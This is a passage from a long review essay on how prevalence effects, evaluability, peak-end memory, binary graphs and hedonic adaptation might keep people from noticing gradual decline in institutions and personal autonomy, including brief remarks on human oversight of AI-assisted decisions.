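*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found a similar split in a search task where people looked for a letter T among Ls. When targets were rare, the 106 people who received feedback missed more of them, while the 98 who received none missed no more than before but raised more false alarms. The absence of feedback does not always widen a category, though. Lyu and colleagues mention a study in which fingerprint examiners became stricter with feedback and did not shift either way without it.

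These experiments made targets rarer, but feedback should matter just as much when targets become more common. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that high prevalence typically makes people readier to report a target. If abuses become more common, people who reliably find out which of their earlier judgments were right should therefore become more alert to new abuses, while people who never find out should become more tolerant.

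### How much of a decline could a moving boundary hide?

In 2022 Levari argued that range-frequency theory can explain the effect. In this theory, a judgment depends on an item's rank and on its position in the range. Once blue dots are rare, a bluish-purple dot ranks above almost every other dot a person has recently seen, so it seems bluer. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) reports that Levari found the effect shrank or disappeared when he also extended the range of the rarer category. This would lower the ambiguous dot's position in the range and so offset its higher rank.

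The theory can be used to estimate how much a moving boundary could hide. Suppose officials' acts are rated from 0 (harmless) to 100 (flagrantly abusive). At first 6% of the acts lie above 50, and later half do. In both periods, the acts below 50 are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and the rest evenly between 50 and 100. A citizen compares each act only with recent ones, giving equal weight to its rank among them and its position within their range, and calls it an abuse if the combined score is above the midpoint.

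| What the citizen's judgment depends on | Boundary at first | Boundary later | Share of acts the citizen calls abuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range only | 50 | 50 | Rises from 6% to 50% |
| Range and rank equally | 35 | 50 | Rises from 35% to 50% |
| Rank only | 27 | 50 | Stays at 50% |

With equal weights, an act at 40 counts as an abuse at first but not later. The citizen still sees things getting worse, but the increase looks much smaller than it is. Only a citizen who judged purely by rank would miss the increase altogether, and the salary experiments of Birnbaum and Rouvere suggest that people do not judge that way. The calculation also leaves out new kinds of abuse worse than anything seen before, which would stretch the range and make middling abuses look milder still.

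*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour shift in two experiments. The timing and size of the shift fitted both range-frequency theory and a rival theory in which people keep resetting their criterion. The study also found that the mix of colours changed how similar the colours looked to people who were not sorting them into categories, so the effect may go beyond the use of the word "blue".

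### How general and how reliable the effect is

Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is a universal feature of categorisation. They point out that it seems to occur in judgments of women's body size but not of men's, and suggest that it may depend on what people have learned from the media and those around them. The evidence on men is more mixed than this implies. In *Changes in the prevalence of muscular, but not thin, bodies*, Devine, Germain and colleagues (2025) report that young men's judgments shifted when muscular bodies became more or less common, but not when thin ones did.

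Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare. The network's judgements then shifted in the opposite direction to those of Levari's students, and it missed 39% of the rare cases. They conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. However, the network had learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback, and people given feedback also become stricter about rare cases. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence on whether the human effect is universal.

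Limited evidence suggests that the effect extends to more abstract material. Devine and colleagues report replicating it for ethical judgments in 2021. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people included milder symptoms in the concept of mental illness when clear symptoms were less common, but the effects were small. Ammalainen and Eppinger note in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that some people, particularly older adults, do not show the effect at all.

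Even the original dot experiment has not always replicated. In March 2026, Lukas Roeseler wrote on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page where researchers propose studies for replication, that he had reproduced the experiment's results from the original data. A student he supervised then failed to replicate them with new participants online. Lyu and colleagues did find the effect online, so the setting alone cannot explain the failure. On balance, the widening of colour categories without feedback looks real, while the effect for bodies is unsettled. The evidence for narrowing, which matters most for a worsening society, comes mainly from one small experiment with dots.

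### Do people judge abuses like dots?

In all these experiments, one person judges a long series of similar items alone, usually within a few seconds each. Voters, however, hear about political scandals irregularly, with long gaps, and opposition parties tell them what to think of each one. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization* (Dolan, 2022) quotes Devine's own warning that the experiments require rapid decisions, while real shifts are slow and the decisions have high stakes. Albrecht and Spektor point out that it is also unclear whether the changed boundary lasts once the recent examples disappear.

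Some officials work in conditions much closer to those of the laboratory. A complaints officer may read thirty files a day, and a clerk who checks an AI system's decisions on benefit claims may approve or reject hundreds. In 2016 Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported that American asylum judges were slightly more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one. The order of cases can therefore affect even trained people making high-stakes decisions, though this was an effect of one case on the next rather than a lasting change of standard. A shift among such officials could do more harm than one among voters, because voters depend on them to warn of problems.

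These officials rarely get good feedback. A court may overturn a complaints officer's decision, but only if somebody appeals, and the ruling may come two years later. Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing a few cases with known answers into the work of medical experts. A complaints office could do something similar with anonymised files from ten years ago. If its staff now dismissed complaints that their predecessors had upheld, the office would have direct evidence that its standard had moved.

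How common abuses appear to be can also differ from how common they are. If a government silences the press while its abuses multiply, citizens will see fewer of them. Their idea of what counts as an abuse might not narrow, but they would have few cases to apply it to.

The experiments give only limited reason to think that laws and written definitions keep a category fixed. In the shape experiment, Lyu and colleagues gave everyone a written description of the two categories, with examples, and people who started without feedback still widened theirs. But many laws are less vague than a description of roundness. If police may hold a suspect for no more than 48 hours without charge, a 60-hour detention is illegal however many others there have been. A ban on "excessive force" leaves far more doubtful cases, and officials could come to excuse more of them without any change in the law's wording.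 Courts can counter this by comparing new cases with old ones, if they go back far enough. If they mostly cite recent rulings that are already more lenient, following precedent will continue the drift.

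## Comparison experiments: attributes that are hard to judge alone

A court can compare a new case with an old one by reading both files, but a citizen judging the courts themselves can usually look only at today's courts. Psychologists study how having a comparison affects judgment by showing some people two options side by side and others only one of them.

### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. Students who saw only one offered more for the smaller dictionary, an average of $24 compared with $20 for the larger.

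Hsee attributes the reversal to evaluability, which is how easily people can tell whether an attribute's value is good or bad when they see it alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. People who see only one dictionary (separate evaluation) therefore go by the cover, while those who see both (joint evaluation) notice that one has twice as many entries.

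A student who reads "10,000 entries" understands the number but doesn't know whether it is good. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a traveller who hears that a hotel room abroad costs $50 a night. The traveller knows what $50 is worth, but not whether it is a good price in that country.

The dictionary study is less solid than its fame suggests. The overall reversal was highly significant, but the difference between the prices given when each dictionary was judged alone could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.1). Two later experiments in the same paper found clearer differences. One asked students what salary they would pay a programmer, and the other asked what they would pay for a CD changer whose sound quality was given as a percentage of distortion.

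| Option | Average offer when seen alone | Average offer when seen with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary: 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary: 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| Programmer: 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| Programmer: 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| CD changer: 0.003% distortion, holds 5 CDs | $212 | $228 |
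| CD changer: 0.01% distortion, holds 20 CDs | $256 | $204 |
| The same 5-CD changer, range of distortion known | $222 | $222 |
| The same 20-CD changer, range of distortion known | $177 | $186 |

In the last two rows, Hsee had told participants that distortion in most CD changers runs from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst), and the reversal disappeared. Knowing the range helped people judge the distortion figure, as seeing a rival product had. People who saw only the 20-CD changer now offered $177 instead of $256, because they could tell that its sound was close to the worst on the market.

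### Knowing the average and knowing the range

Hsee and colleagues then tested how much different kinds of background knowledge help. They asked 294 students to rate the academic potential of Jane, a fictional foreign applicant, from 0 to 10. Each student saw one score for Jane on a test they had never heard of. Some knew nothing else about the test, some knew the average score was 1,250, and some knew scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

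| What students knew | Score 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| The average | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| The range | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.3 |

Students who had no other information rated Jane almost the same whether her score was the worst possible or the best. Students who knew the average mainly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. The study compared different students, and none of them watched a score fall. But a citizen who judged institutions the same way each year, knowing only what is normal, would hardly notice a decline from excellent to fairly good. The citizen's judgment would change only when the institutions dropped below normal, perhaps after most of the decline had already happened.

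Evaluability also suggests why erosion might be harder to judge than abolition, even when it happens in large steps. According to Hsee and colleagues, people can often judge an attribute on its own if it has only two possible values, because they know which value is better. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* similarly observes that the attributes people can judge only by comparison are almost always quantitative. A country either has a constitutional court or it doesn't, but how independent the court remains is a matter of degree.

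An experiment by Lowenthal (1993), which Hsee and colleagues review, shows this contrast in politics. One candidate for Congress would bring 5,000 jobs but had been convicted of a misdemeanour. The other would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People who saw both voted for the first candidate, while those who rated the candidates separately preferred the second. A voter can judge a conviction on its own, but needs some idea of employment statistics to judge whether 5,000 jobs is a lot.

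### How well the findings replicate

Researchers have recently replicated one version of the reversal, the "less is better" effect. In experiments by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one option valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. They also valued 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup more than 8 ounces that did not fill a large cup. When people saw both options, the effect reversed.

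*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023) calls its replication mostly successful. A conference summary, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), gives figures for 403 participants. The "less is better" effect appeared in all three repeated experiments. It was 0.99 standard deviations in one (originally 0.70) and 0.76 in another (originally 0.97), but only 0.32 in the ice cream experiment (originally 0.74).

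Support was weaker for the expected result that people who see both options prefer the one with more. This matters for institutions because the remedies depend on that preference. People do seem to neglect what they cannot judge alone, but showing them a second option for comparison may not reliably correct this.

### Three sources of evaluability

*General Evaluability Theory* (Hsee and Zhang, 2010) extends the idea from reversals to the broader question of when people react differently to different values of something they care about. In the theory, this depends on whether people see the options together (mode), what they know about the range and distribution of values (knowledge), and whether they have an innate scale for the attribute (nature). One of these can make up for the lack of another, as with the CD changers.

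An innate scale is one that people have without learning it. People can tell that a room is too cold without comparing it to another, but they are impressed by a diamond they own mainly when it is larger than other people's. Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, describe a telephone survey in 31 Chinese cities that tested this difference. Researchers asked residents how warm their room was, how much their jewellery was worth, and how happy they were with each. Within a city, people with warmer rooms were happier with the temperature, and people with more valuable jewellery were happier with their jewellery. When the researchers compared cities, residents of cities with warmer rooms were also happier with the temperature, but residents of cities with more valuable jewellery were no happier with their jewellery.

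The survey covered a single moment, and cities differ in many ways besides temperature and jewellery. Still, it suggests that when everyone suffers a loss at once, whether people mind may depend on what is lost. People would feel it if a whole country's rooms grew colder, but they might not mind if everyone's jewellery lost value together, because nobody would fall behind the neighbours.

### Institutional quality

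Mode, knowledge and nature all make institutional quality hard to judge. A citizen lives under one set of institutions at a time, which is mostly separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint evaluation as ends of a continuum, because someone who views houses one at a time still remembers the earlier ones. An emigrant or an elderly voter can compare governments in the same way, as far as memory allows. But few people have the relevant knowledge, such as how long a lawsuit takes in the best-run country or how often governments elsewhere ignore a ruling. It is also very unlikely that people have an innate scale for judicial independence.

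Some failures of institutions, however, are easy to judge alone. In a 1992 experiment by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Without a comparison, they could see that $600 and $800 were unequal but not whether $500 was a good result.

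By the same reasoning, declines that harm everyone equally may be the hardest to evaluate. A court that openly favours the rich will offend people who have never seen another court, because they can compare how it treats rich and poor. If a court system becomes equally slow and timid for everyone, they have no such comparison to make.

### Personal autonomy

Personal autonomy may be easier to judge on its own. People make some decisions themselves and hand over others on the same day, so they can compare the two experiences. They also know roughly how much autonomy can vary, from arranging one's own life to having someone else arrange every hour of it.

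People may even have an innate scale for autonomy. In their self-determination theory, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan count autonomy as a basic psychological need, along with competence and close relationships. Tu and Hsee connect innate preferences with basic needs of this kind, and their examples include social acceptance. If people judge autonomy the way they judge room temperature, they should feel its loss even when everyone around them loses it too.

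Experiments confirm that people value control for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had to separate this value from the practical benefits of being in charge. In their experiment, one participant, the principal, could make a decision about a project or delegate it to another, the agent. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to invest. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort they would require from the agent in order to delegate.

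At exactly that level, the principal should be indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. Each option is a lottery with known chances and payments. Later in the experiment, Bartling and colleagues offered principals the same two lotteries with no decision attached, and measured the sure sum that each principal considered as good as each lottery. For someone who cares only about payoffs, the two sums should be equal. On average, the delegation lottery was worth about 17% more. So if the lottery from keeping control was worth 100 points, a typical principal would have let the agent decide only if the delegation lottery was worth about 117.

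*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) found that people in both France and Japan place intrinsic value on making decisions. Of the three possible motives tested, only the wish to rely on oneself was significant, not the wish for power or for independence from others. Self-reliance could make people reluctant to hand decisions to a machine as well as to a person. The value may be weaker for decisions that people make together, though. In other experiments, teams that agreed easily placed much less intrinsic value on deciding than individuals did, often no detectable value, while teams in conflict placed a very high value on it.

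All this shows that people care about control, but Hsee and colleagues already assume that people care about the attribute in question. They ask whether people can judge its level. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) likewise argues that people can care very much about a kind of value and still give it little weight because it is hard to evaluate. The principals also faced an explicit choice between keeping a decision and giving it up, which is closer to joint than to separate evaluation. Nobody tested whether they could tell how much control they had left after losing a few percent a year.

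People can also need something without having an innate scale for judging how much of it they have. They need vitamin C, for example, but cannot sense their level of it, and sailors once learned of the shortage only when they fell ill. Self-determination theory also defines autonomy as acting willingly and feeling that one's actions are one's own. Someone who gladly follows an AI system's advice can feel fully autonomous in that sense while losing the capacity to make decisions that take effect. Even if people had an innate scale for that feeling, it would not warn them of the loss.

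People think about degrees of control when asked. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about AI agents that could carry out tasks in nine areas of life, such as travel, health and money. In their own words, respondents often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say. Those who feared that automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation, but privacy concerns had no independent association with how much automation people wanted. This may be because people can feel fulfilment directly but cannot tell how much privacy they have, although a correlation in one survey is weak evidence for that explanation.

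The respondents could still refuse the arrangements they were considering. Tu and Hsee point out that people often choose by comparing options and then live with only the one they chose. Someone who signs up for an AI assistant may weigh it carefully against doing the work alone. Three years and many updates later, the assistant may decide far more than it did at first, and nothing prompts the user to compare again.

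### Supplying a comparison

People can use archived records to compare an institution with its earlier self, or they can compare it with its counterpart in another country. An index, such as the democracy ratings that several research groups publish, can also show the range of scores. A score alone would help little, since students who knew only Jane's score rated 1,100 and 1,400 almost the same.

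Range-frequency theory implies that a given difference seems smaller within a wider range, so the choice of range also matters. A country's five-point loss looks small on a scale that runs from dictatorship to model democracy, but much worse on one that includes only established democracies.

Hsee advises sellers to seek a direct comparison when their product is better on an attribute that is hard to judge, and to avoid one when its advantage is easy to see. A government with new roads and weakened courts has the same reason to avoid comparison, since voters can easily see the roads but find the courts hard to judge without one.

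Comparison can mislead through "distinction bias", in which people who compare options overestimate how much the difference will affect their happiness. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari and colleagues, 2021) repeated experiments on this bias. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* records the outcome as mixed, but the main pattern appeared in the first experiment. People who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 predicted too much extra happiness from the larger number. A ranking could make two countries look more different than they would feel to live in. But how a country feels to live in is a poor guide to its courts, because their protection matters most to people who have not needed it yet.

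A more serious objection is that an index may make the wrong thing easy to judge. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines evaluability bias as weighting an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate instead of how much it matters on reflection. Donors, for example, can judge a charity's administration costs more easily than the number of lives it saves. Hsee and colleagues make a related distinction between what people ultimately care about and an indirect measure of it. For someone who understands the numbers, a cholesterol reading can be easier to judge than health.

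Suppose a public agency reports that an official signs 98% of the decisions its AI system recommends. Readers can evaluate that figure at once because they know the best possible value is 100%. But if the official spends ten seconds on each file, the signature is very weak evidence that the official, rather than the system, is deciding. The agency could also report how long officials spend on each file and how often they overrule the system. To judge those figures, readers would need to know their range, and nobody can say in advance how often a good official should disagree.

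## Experiments on remembered sequences and graphs of change

Someone who has lived in a country for the past thirty years has to condense a long sequence of events into one assessment to say how its courts have done over that time. Psychologists have studied how people make such assessments of pain, films and games, and how a graph of the same sequence can change them.

### Pain with a better ending

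In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about 1 °C. Most students found the last 30 seconds less unpleasant, but still unpleasant. When the experimenter asked which trial they would repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it added 30 seconds of discomfort to the same 60 seconds of pain.

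Seventeen of the students correctly said that this trial had lasted longer, so many of them knew it was longer but did not take that into account when choosing. Their choices depended on how much relief they felt at the end. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split six to five in favour of the shorter one.

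These choices fit the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. They also show duration neglect, in which the length of an experience has little effect on how people later judge it. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) contrast this with summation over time, in which every further moment of misery makes the experience worse. Suppose one person rates their discomfort every five minutes as 2, 5 and 8, and another as 2, 5, 8 and 4. The second episode is worse if the ratings are added up (19 against 15), but better if only the peak and the end are averaged (6 against 8). In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people who read such lists judged the second episode to be much less bad.

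Studies of patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, gave similar results. In the first, by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, patients reported their pain every minute during examinations lasting 4 to 69 minutes. Their pain at the worst and last moments predicted well how they later judged the examination, but its length had no significant effect on their judgment, even a month afterwards.

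*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which prolonged the examination but made its ending less painful. These patients rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group. Over about the next five years, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, against 48% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctor had found.

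The trial supports duration neglect better than it supports the peak-end rule. The patients' ratings correlated most strongly with their average pain (0.56), followed by peak pain (0.44) and final pain (0.33), and hardly at all with duration (0.10). Duration mattered just as little to the patients who received no anaesthetic, which weakens critics' objection that most colonoscopy patients were sedated and that sedation could distort their memories.

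Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from this literature. The peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with people's later judgments, while duration had essentially no effect. The overall average predicted those judgments about as well. The peak, end and average are correlated in most episodes, so separating their effects requires a carefully designed study.

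### When duration counts

Kahneman and colleagues expected people to take duration into account when an experience is much longer or shorter than they had anticipated. How information is presented can also matter. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, gave 113 students descriptions of other people's discomfort, either as lists of ratings or as bar charts. Length made almost no difference to students who read the lists, but those who saw the charts gave longer episodes clearly worse ratings.

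The charts all had room for 50 minutes, so a longer episode filled more of the frame. In a second experiment with 120 students, Liersch and McKenzie cut some charts off where the episode ended, and much of the neglect of duration returned. The students had apparently been judging how much of the chart the bars filled. A chart of an institution's decline therefore gives viewers little sense of how long the decline has lasted if it starts when the decline began.

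Liersch and McKenzie also doubt that the peak-end rule describes most individuals. Among students who read the original kind of list, 59% seemed to average all the ratings and only 19% to rely on the peak and the end. But with a slightly different layout, 58% seemed to rely on the peak and the end, so these shares are not very stable.

The main problem with applying these findings to slow declines is the timescale. *Memories of colonoscopy* concerns examinations of about half an hour, and the cold-water trials lasted 90 seconds at most. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the peak and the end lose their influence between three and seven weeks after an event, when people start to rely more on what they know about such events in general. It also describes a study in which people judging whole days largely ignored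 how the day ended, and their average feeling, weighted by the length of each part, best predicted their verdict. A voter looking back on ten years of government may therefore rely less on particular moments than on a general belief about what the country is like, which could easily be out of date.

### Direction and speed

People also care whether a sequence improves or worsens. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Of those who preferred the French restaurant, 80% wanted to go there in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, one in each month, 57% saved the French one for last. In other research the paper cites, most people preferred a job with rising wages to an otherwise identical job with flat or falling ones.

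One explanation combines adaptation with loss aversion. If people get used to each level as they reach it, a rising sequence feels like a series of gains and a falling one like a series of losses, and losses weigh more than equal gains. This implies that people should hate a steady decline if each loss is large enough to notice. In a slow decline, the losses may be too small.

People also have to see the events as a sequence. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule two weekends, one with an irritating aunt and one with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first so that things would improve, but only 52% did when the weekends were six months apart. Impatience to see the friends probably explains part of the difference, but Loewenstein and Prelec also argue that events far apart in time feel less like parts of one series. People may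 likewise see three attacks on a court's independence over twelve years as separate events.

Hsee and Abelson (1991), in *Velocity Relation*, proposed that satisfaction depends on how fast an outcome is changing (its velocity) as well as on its level. Loewenstein and Prelec describe one of Hsee and Abelson's studies, in which participants played a game where the chance of winning rose or fell at one of three speeds. People were more satisfied when the chance rose than when it fell, and the difference was greater when the change was faster. A slower fall of the same size should therefore cause less dissatisfaction while it is happening.

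However, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction* (Hsee, Abelson and Salovey, 1991), a questionnaire study, found that velocity counted for more when an outcome was described as a change rather than as a level. Reporting that "court delays grew by 1% this year" may thus invite readers to judge the speed, and 1% sounds harmless, while reporting the current delay invites them to judge the level, which may be awful.

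### Verdicts on the same thirty years

The peak-end rule and the velocity relation make different predictions about slow decline. Suppose a citizen rates the country's courts on a scale from 0 to 100 once a year for thirty years. In the table, the peak is the worst year's rating, and the peak-end verdict is the average of that rating and the last year's.

| What happens to the yearly rating | Average | Peak-end verdict | Change in the last year |
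|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Falls by 1 a year, from 80 to 50 | 65 | 50 | −1 |
| Stays at 80, then drops to 50 in the last year | 79 | 50 | −30 |
| Falls by 2 a year to 40, then rises by 1 a year to 50 | 55 | 45 | +1 |

A citizen who follows the peak-end rule registers the slow decline. Because the last year is also the worst, this citizen rates the courts 50, the same as after a sudden collapse. If the peak were the best year instead, the rating would be 65, still well below 80. A citizen who judges only by the speed of change barely distinguishes the slow decline from no change, and is happiest with the courts in the last row, which have the lowest average.

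Only the velocity relation implies that slowness itself makes a decline easier to accept, and Hsee and Abelson hold that people judge by level as well as speed. Alaybek and colleagues found that the peak and the end affected how people judged past experiences more than the trend did. People may think of the speed of change when asked how things are going, but of the worst and most recent parts when asked how the last thirty years have been.

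The peak-end rule also applies to what people felt at the time. If the citizen's standard falls along with the courts, each year's rating stays close to normal, and the worst and last years do not stand out in memory. Standards for weather seem to shift quickly. The environmental magazine Grist reports earlier research in which people based their sense of normal temperatures on the past two to eight years.

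### The lake that stopped freezing

A graph can remind people of a past they no longer use as their standard, but some graphs do this better than others. Residents of Princeton, New Jersey, used to skate on Lake Carnegie every winter, but the ice is now rarely thick enough. Grace Liu, then a student there, reconstructed the lake's history from newspaper archives and interviews. She told Grist that people had noticed they could skate less often but did not necessarily connect this with climate change.

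*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether a yes-or-no record makes gradual warming more striking. Participants read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers generated the two sets of data to be equally correlated with time.

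SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the results of three experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Lake graph | Temperature graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional town | 766 | Perceived impact of climate change, 1 to 10 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Five real lakes | 235 | Perceived impact, 1 to 10 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Fictional town, with a question about sudden shifts | 392 | Share who saw a sudden shift | 73% | 56% |

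The study's abstract gives slightly different numbers of participants (799 in the main experiments and 398 in the follow-ups) and reports a difference in perceived impact of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. People who saw the lake graph also thought the temperature had risen more, though they had seen no temperatures. According to Grist, the effect persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperature data.

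Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to an illusion of a sudden shift. They support this explanation with a computational model and the answers to the question about shifts. Such an illusion can arise even when the change is steady. If the chance of a freeze falls evenly from 95% to 5% over 81 winters, the lake will freeze in about 17 of the first 20 winters and about 3 of the last 20. A viewer sees a frozen era and an ice-free era, and looks for the year when one replaced the other. In the third experiment, people who saw the lake graph also agreed more about when the biggest shift had happened.

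This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In both groups, people who saw a shift rated the impact higher, but they may have seen a shift because the change already struck them as large. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, acknowledges that emotion and reduced mental effort could contribute. The graphs differed in subject as well as format. Everyone had read that the town loved skating, so a lake without ice was plainly a loss, whereas few people can say whether a given average temperature is good or bad for a town. This difference in what Hsee calls evaluability could produce much of the effect without any illusion. A graph marking each winter as above or below a certain temperature would have helped to separate the explanations.

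The people who saw the temperature graph also noticed the change, since they rated its impact at 6.6 out of 10. The graph showed them 81 winters at once, while residents live through one winter at a time. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how to display a slow change than of why people living through it might miss it.

### Yes-or-no markers for institutions

In *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, Dubey writes that a lake's switch from frozen to unfrozen marks a threshold, because something that used to happen no longer does. Civic life has equivalents, such as whether a country holds or cancels an election that is due.

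But a yes-or-no marker reveals a gradual change only if conditions are already near its threshold. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below 0 °C, and winters vary around their long-run average with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the long-run average is −2 °C, warming by 3 °C cuts the chance of a freeze from 84% to 31%. If it is −6 °C, the same warming cuts the chance only from 99.9% to 93%, and a graph of the lake's freezes would show almost no change. Real lakes also differ in how close they are to the threshold. Liu compared Lake Carnegie with 19 other lakes that freeze in some years, and Princeton University (2021) quotes her as saying that some of them had frozen every year until recently.

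Elections are like the colder lake. A government can weaken the courts and the press for a decade while holding every election on time, so a yes-or-no record of elections would show no change. But whether a lake freezes doesn't depend on who is watching, while a government that wants to appear democratic has good reason to keep holding elections, and may hold them because people use them to judge whether a country is democratic.

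Markers with lower thresholds should work better. A watchdog could record each year whether the government obeyed every ruling of the highest court, or each month whether any reporter attended the council meeting. The answer would sometimes be no even in good times, so the share of yeses could fall gradually, as it did at Lake Carnegie.

These displays hide the size of each failure. A government that ignored one minor ruling gets the same "no" as one that ignored every ruling, and once every year is a "no", the graph cannot show things getting worse. Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, told Grist that binary graphs tend to lose some of the data's complexity and richness. The illusion of a sudden shift could also mislead people about causes. If viewers believe that the courts broke down in 2014, they may blame whoever governed then for a decline that began twenty years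 earlier.

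## Panel studies: do people get used to lasting changes?

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of feelings about a lasting change. Psychologists look for it mainly in panel studies, which survey the same people year after year. The idea became famous before anyone had such data.

### The treadmill and the lottery winners

In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied Helson's adaptation-level theory to happiness. They proposed that good and bad experiences shift a person's neutral point, so the feelings fade and the person returns to neutral (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018, *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*). Brickman and Campbell called this a hedonic treadmill because, in their view, only a constant supply of new improvements could keep a person happy. They concluded that the happiest adult is one who had "a moderately unhappy childhood".

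The hedonic treadmill theory implies that neither good policy nor lasting misgovernment can change a population's happiness for long.

The classic evidence came in 1978, when Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The textbook chapter *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) quotes an influential 1984 review that summarised these results as showing that lottery winners are no happier than other people and quadriplegics no less happy.

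The second half of that claim is wrong. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, calculated that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large difference. Brickman and his colleagues had themselves conceded that the victims' answers gave the theory less support, in a passage that Prati and Senik (2026) quote in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*

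The study could not have shown adaptation, because each person was questioned only once. The average of 2.96 could mean that the victims dropped to 1 after the accident and then climbed most of the way back, or that they dropped to 2.96 and stayed there. The victims remembered being much happier before the accident than the comparison group remembered being in the past (4.41 against 3.32), but nobody had asked them at the time.

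### What the panels found, event by event

The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked thousands of people every year since 1984 how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. When participants marry, lose a job or lose a partner, researchers can compare each person's answers from before and after the event.

The short-term changes in the table are Prati and Senik's estimates from answers West Germans gave in the mid-1980s. The later results come mostly from the research that Diener and colleagues review.

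| Event | Change in life satisfaction in the year of the event (0 to 10) | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.21 | On average, people returned to their earlier level fairly quickly |
| Death of a spouse | −0.60 | Recovery took about eight years and was not quite complete |
| Losing a job | −0.84 | Satisfaction stayed low while people were out of work |
| New disability | −0.14 (not distinguishable from zero) | Very little recovery over an average of seven years |

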